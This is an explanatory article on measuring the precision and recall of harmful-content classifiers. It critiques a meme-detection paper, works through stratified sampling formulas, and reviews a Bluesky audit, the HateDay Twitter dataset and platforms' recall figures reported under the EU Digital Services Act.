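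**What the method saw** is the most important question here. In the main test, the model trained on a dataset named HatefulMemes and then judged memes from HarMeme, which concerns COVID-19 and politics. The database came from HarMeme's own training data, which has 3,013 labelled memes. Mei and colleagues state this openly and also publish results without the database, which makes the effect easy to see. All the models below are versions of Qwen2VL-7B:

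| Version | Labelled HarMeme examples | Accuracy on HarMeme |
|---|---|---|
| RA-HMD, separate classifier | None | 52.2% |
| RA-HMD, answer in words | None | 60.3% |
| Rule that never flags anything | None | 65.0% |
| Original model with database | Consulted | 72.4% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning with database | Consulted | 75.4% |
| RA-HMD with database | Consulted | 81.7% |
| RA-HMD trained on HarMeme | Used in training | 88.1% |

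RA-HMD was less accurate than a rule that flags nothing when it had no labelled examples from HarMeme. Once it had them, it beat ordinary fine-tuning by 6.3 points using the same database. It therefore makes better use of labelled examples from a new source, which is valuable to a platform that can label some memes quickly. But this gain doesn't show that RA-HMD would also beat fine-tuning on targets for which no labelled examples exist.

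The poor results without a database don't measure the loss on new targets either. HatefulMemes labels hate and HarMeme labels harm, so the database examples may have taught the model a new definition as well as new targets. A new dataset also doesn't always contain new targets. MAMI, another test dataset, contains memes about women, but HatefulMemes already includes attacks based on gender.

**The number of harmful cases** is adequate for a rough estimate. HarMeme's test set has 124 harmful memes and 230 harmless ones. The lead of 6.3 points over ordinary fine-tuning is about 22 memes, which is probably more than chance. If recall were 80%, its margin of error would be about 7 points, before allowing for several attacks on the same target.

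An accuracy of 81.7% means about 65 errors but leaves recall unknown. Recall would be 48% if all the errors were misses and 100% if all were false alarms. The AUROC of 0.888 shows that the model ranks memes well, but not how many attacks it catches at the threshold in use. On Harm-P, a dataset of memes about US politics, Mei and colleagues report F1 instead. RA-HMD with the database scored 66.4, which is lower than the 67.8 that flagging every meme would score.

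Checking the arithmetic reveals one error, which has little effect on the claim. The paper lists 91 hateful and 58 harmless memes in the test set of MultiOFF, another of its datasets. Ordinary fine-tuning without examples had an accuracy of 63.1% and an F1 of 29.7 on this set. Those scores are possible only if the set has at most 67 hateful memes, so the table probably swaps the two counts. The paper gives no recall for either class on HarMeme, so readers cannot check the accuracy reported there in the same way.

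Testing RA-HMD on unseen targets would require little extra work. The tester would choose some targets in HarMeme, remove every meme that mentions them from both the training data and the database, and measure recall and false alarms on the removed memes. The removal covers the database because it counts as training data for any method that looks up labelled examples. A second run, with those memes back in the database, would show how much the labelled examples help.

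## Measuring recall on live content

A platform cannot measure its classifier's recall by reviewing only flagged posts, because every attack the classifier misses is among the posts it didn't flag. If moderators review 1,000 flagged posts and confirm that 840 are harmful, precision is 84%, but recall could be 95% or 5%.

Estimating recall requires a sample of all content, while precision can be estimated from flagged content alone. Appeals reveal few of the harmful posts a classifier missed, since users mostly appeal against removals. User reports reveal some, but only those that somebody saw and bothered to report.

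### An audit of Bluesky

The social network Bluesky publishes both its posts and its moderation labels, so outsiders can sample labelled posts as well as random ones. In *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026) sampled 1,000 posts that the service had labelled and 1,000 random posts, all from 2025. Two of the paper's authors judged whether each post was unsafe under Bluesky's policies, and a third settled disagreements.

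They judged 83.7% of the labelled posts unsafe, which is the precision of Bluesky's labels. They found 27 unsafe posts in the random sample. Bluesky had labelled six of them, a recall of 22.2% (Wilson interval 11% to 41%).

| Type of harm | Unsafe posts in the random sample | Labelled by Bluesky | Recall | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Types labelled mostly by software | 10 | 6 | 60% | 31% to 83% |
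| Types labelled mostly by people | 17 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 18% |
| All | 27 | 6 | 22% | 11% to 41% |

Software labels most pornography, nudity, gore and self-harm, usually within seconds. People label most threats, rudeness and intolerance towards protected groups, typically after more than a week. Attacks on particular targets therefore fall mainly in the second row, where the service caught none. Singh and colleagues point out that moderators usually see only posts that someone has reported or the system has flagged.

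The precision figure depends on how posts were sampled. The sample contained about 111 posts for each of nine labels, although Bluesky applied the "porn" label 7.4 million times and the "threat" label fewer than 12,000 times. All 111 sampled "porn" labels were correct, compared with 51% of the "rude" ones. Weighting each label by how often Bluesky used it raises precision to about 0.95.

The audit has other limits. The annotators saw replies without the surrounding conversation, and they agreed with Bluesky's labels on 71.5% of replies but 90.9% of other posts. The audit covered labels on posts but not the other 2.4 million labels Bluesky put on whole accounts, so some of the 21 apparent misses may have come from accounts it had already acted against. The recall of 0.222 is for the whole service, including its human moderators and fixed rules, rather than for any one classifier.

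### Sampling when harm is rare

A random sample of 1,000 posts yielded 27 unsafe ones partly because Bluesky's policies cover everything from nudity to rudeness. For a narrower harm, the same sample might contain two or three cases. The tester can then sample flagged and unflagged posts separately:

1. Count the flagged posts (F) and the unflagged posts (U) over a fixed period.
2. Label a random sample of each group.
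3. Calculate the harmful share of the flagged sample (*p*) and of the unflagged sample (*m*).
4. Scale both shares up to the size of their groups.

recall = F*p* / (F*p* + U*m*)

Suppose a classifier flags 10,000 of a million posts, and 84% of its flags are correct, so it has caught 8,400 harmful posts. The tester labels 5,000 of the 990,000 unflagged posts and finds 15 harmful ones, or 0.3%, which implies about 2,970 misses. Recall is 8,400 / (8,400 + 2,970), or about 0.74.

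The 95% interval for 15 out of 5,000 is 0.18% to 0.49%, or about 1,800 to 4,900 misses. Recall could therefore be from 0.63 to 0.82. Uncertainty about precision widens this range very little if the tester has labelled 1,000 flagged posts.

If the tester pooled the two samples without weighting them, the 840 harmful posts that the classifier caught and the 15 that it missed would give a misleading recall of 98%.

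Dividing the unflagged posts into score bands and sampling each one can narrow the range. Suppose 2,500 of the misses are among the 50,000 posts just below the threshold, and the other 470 are among the 940,000 with lower scores. Labelling 2,500 posts from each band would reduce the margin of error from about 10 points to 6 for the same amount of work. The tester should still sample the lowest-scoring posts, because a classifier that depends on familiar names may give a very low score to an attack on an unfamiliar target.

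Labelling mistakes also matter more when harm is rare. If annotators wrongly label 0.2% of harmless posts as harmful, they will mislabel about ten posts in a sample of 5,000. If ten of the 15 apparent misses were such mistakes, recall would be 0.89 instead of 0.74. A second group of annotators should therefore check every post labelled harmful in the unflagged sample, mixed with posts labelled harmless so that they can't guess the first label. Checking some of the posts labelled harmless would also catch harmful posts that the first group missed.

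The same method gives a higher recall for Bluesky than the published figure. Singh and colleagues collected 1.14 billion posts, of which 11.9 million, or 1.04%, had labels. At a precision of 0.95, correctly labelled posts were about 0.99% of the total. In the random sample, 21 of the 994 unlabelled posts were unsafe, which implies that missed posts were about 2.09% of the total. Recall is then 0.99 / (0.99 + 2.09), or 0.32, with a range of 0.24 to 0.42 if only the uncertainty from the unlabelled sample is counted. The estimates differ because the random sample happened to contain six labelled posts when about ten would be expected. By either estimate, the service missed most of what the annotators considered unsafe.

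### Targets that are new since training

A general sample contains too few posts about new targets to measure recall on them. Suppose 4,000 of the million posts mention candidates who entered an election after the classifier was trained. A sample of 5,000 unflagged posts would include about 20 that mention these candidates, and probably none that attack them.

The tester can instead apply the method to those 4,000 posts alone. If the classifier flagged 100 of them and 80 flags were correct, it caught 80 attacks. If a sample of 1,000 from the remaining 3,900 contains 20 attacks, the classifier missed about 78. Recall on the new candidates is 80/158, or 0.51, with a range of about 0.40 to 0.61.

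This estimate covers only the posts that the search found. A search for full names will miss nicknames, misspellings and pictures, and a classifier may miss the same posts for the same reason, which would make recall look too high. As a partial check, annotators can record the target of every harmful post they find in the general sample, and the tester can compare those targets with the training data. The tester should then add any new targets that the search missed to the search.

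For comparison, the tester should measure recall on seen targets over the same period. If recall is lower on new targets, the platform is missing a larger share of the attacks on them, but the comparison does not show how much of the difference comes from those targets being absent from the training data.

### When a model chooses the sample

Researchers often use a model to find harmful posts for annotators to label, because random posts are mostly harmless. This saves work but can distort recall. Zhang, Zhang and Mi (2025), in *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All*, built a test set this way from Mastodon, a decentralised social network. They drew 15,000 random English posts and asked a Llama model to sort them, giving it 48 labelled examples in the prompt. They then took equal numbers from the two groups:

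| Llama's verdict | Posts | Posts labelled by people | Posts represented by each labelled one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 2,384 | 1,500 | 1.6 |
| Benign | 12,616 | 1,500 | 8.4 |

The annotators judged 1,202 of the 3,000 posts harmful, using a broad definition that included spam and negative sentiment. Zhang, Zhang and Mi tested the same kind of model and prompt on this set and measured a recall of 0.883, so the model caught about 1,061 harmful posts and missed about 141.

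The published recall gives those misses too little weight. If the model's classifications were the same as in the first round, the 1,061 catches represent about 1,690 posts in the original sample and the 141 misses represent about 1,190, which gives a weighted recall of about 0.59. This correction is rough because some classifications may have changed between rounds, but the corrected recall is far below the published figure.

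The distortion also affects comparisons between models. The test understates the advantage of a rival model that catches attacks the first model missed, because it contains few of those attacks. In the extreme case, where annotators label only what one model flagged, that model's recall is necessarily 100%. If the model is weak on new targets, the test will contain very few attacks on them. Researchers can prevent this by sampling both flagged and unflagged posts, publishing which group each post came from, and weighting the results.

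Searching for posts that resemble known harmful ones causes a similar problem. Singh and colleagues matched 336 labelled Bluesky images with the most similar unlabelled ones and found 36 unsafe posts that both Bluesky and a copy of its published rules had missed. In 22 cases an image classifier's score fell just short of a threshold, and in 14 no rule covered what the classifier had detected. They describe the 36 posts, 10.7% of the unlabelled set, as a lower bound on the loss of recall. But the search selected posts that resembled ones already labelled, so that percentage cannot be converted into recall on the platform. The experiment is more useful as evidence of why the software misses posts.

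### A representative day of Twitter

Tonneau and colleagues avoided preselection by labelling random tweets. For HateDay, they sampled 240,000 tweets posted over 24 hours from 21 September 2022, with 20,000 for each of eight languages and four English-speaking countries. Three people labelled each tweet, and all three agreed on 93.4% of them.

The tests covered publicly available hate speech detectors, Google's Perspective and two small language models. The area under the precision-recall curve was 87.2% on HateCheck but averaged only 9.4% on random tweets. Newer models may do better, but random tweets remain a harder and more realistic test than HateCheck.

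They also calculated how much hate moderators would find by reviewing the tweets that the best detector scored highest:

| Share of all tweets reviewed | Share of hateful tweets found in most samples |
|---|---|
| 1% | 20% to 40% |
| 10% | 70% to 90% |

For Turkish, reviewing 10% would find only about 40%. For English, 10% meant 5.1 million tweets a day. The workload follows from the figures for recall, prevalence and precision:

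share reviewed = recall × prevalence / precision

At the average prevalence of 0.7%, finding 80% of hateful tweets by reviewing 10% of all tweets implies a precision of 5.6%, so moderators would read about 18 tweets for each hateful one they found.

Each sample of 20,000 tweets contained few hateful ones, from 31 for Kenya to 430 for India. If a detector caught nine of Kenya's 31, its recall would be 29%, with a 95% confidence interval from 16% to 47%. The data are also limited to text from one platform on one day. Moderation probably removed few tweets before collection, because they were collected about ten minutes after posting.

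HateDay also gives some evidence about which targets detectors miss. Tonneau and colleagues counted a hateful tweet as missed if it was not among the 1% of tweets that the best detector scored highest. Political targets were overrepresented among the misses in 10 of the 12 samples, and religious targets were underrepresented in 10. Academic datasets contain relatively little political hate, and detectors did better where the targets studied in those datasets more closely matched the targets of real hate (a correlation of 0.76). Performance did not correlate significantly with the amount of labelled data.

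This fits the idea that detectors miss targets they haven't trained on, but the correlation rests on 12 samples and uses published datasets as a stand-in for each detector's training data. Some detectors may also have used a definition of hate speech that excludes political affiliation.

### What platforms have to report

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online services, apart from most small ones, to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. Very large platforms (at least 45 million monthly users in the EU) must report twice a year and break the indicators down by official EU language. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) set a common template for reporting accuracy, precision and recall.

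The instructions specify these figures "for automatically removed content". A platform that followed this wording literally could calculate precision but not recall, because removed content does not include the harmful content the classifier missed.

The first reports to use the template cover the second half of 2025, and most do give a recall figure. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected the figures from eight platforms. The last column below is not in the reports. It gives the share of violating content in the test that would produce the three published figures:

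share = (1 − accuracy) / (1 − recall + recall × (1 − precision) / precision)

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violating content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube (user content) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | 1% |
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | under 1% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | under 2% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | about 7% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | about 74% |
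| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | 96% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | 75% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | no possible share |

If these calculations are right, Pinterest, TikTok and X measured recall on collections that were mostly violating content, which cannot be representative samples of everything users post. Facebook's and Instagram's lower figures could have come from representative samples. The calculations assume that each platform's three figures describe the same cases, which may not be true if the platform averaged results from several systems. Snapchat's figures cannot all describe the same cases, because its precision and recall imply an accuracy of at least 88%, which is higher than the accuracy it reported.

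According to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*, TikTok reported that automated systems acted on 93.8% of violating content without prior human review, and that 97.6% of those decisions proved accurate. These percentages are the same as TikTok's recall and precision figures, so its "recall" seems to be the share of the violations it found that software handled. An attack that both software and moderators missed would not lower that figure.

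YouTube's recall of 0.15% could mean that its fully automated removals cover very little of the violating content, or the figure could be a mistake. YouTube reported a recall of 99.96% for advertisements. These figures are too inconsistent to support a ranking of platforms.

The breakdown by language is also incomplete. Trujillo and colleagues found that only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official languages. The template does not require results by target, so a platform can comply without measuring recall on new targets. It does require platforms to explain each indicator in a column for contextual information, where they could state how they drew the sample, how many violating posts it contained and which targets those posts concerned.
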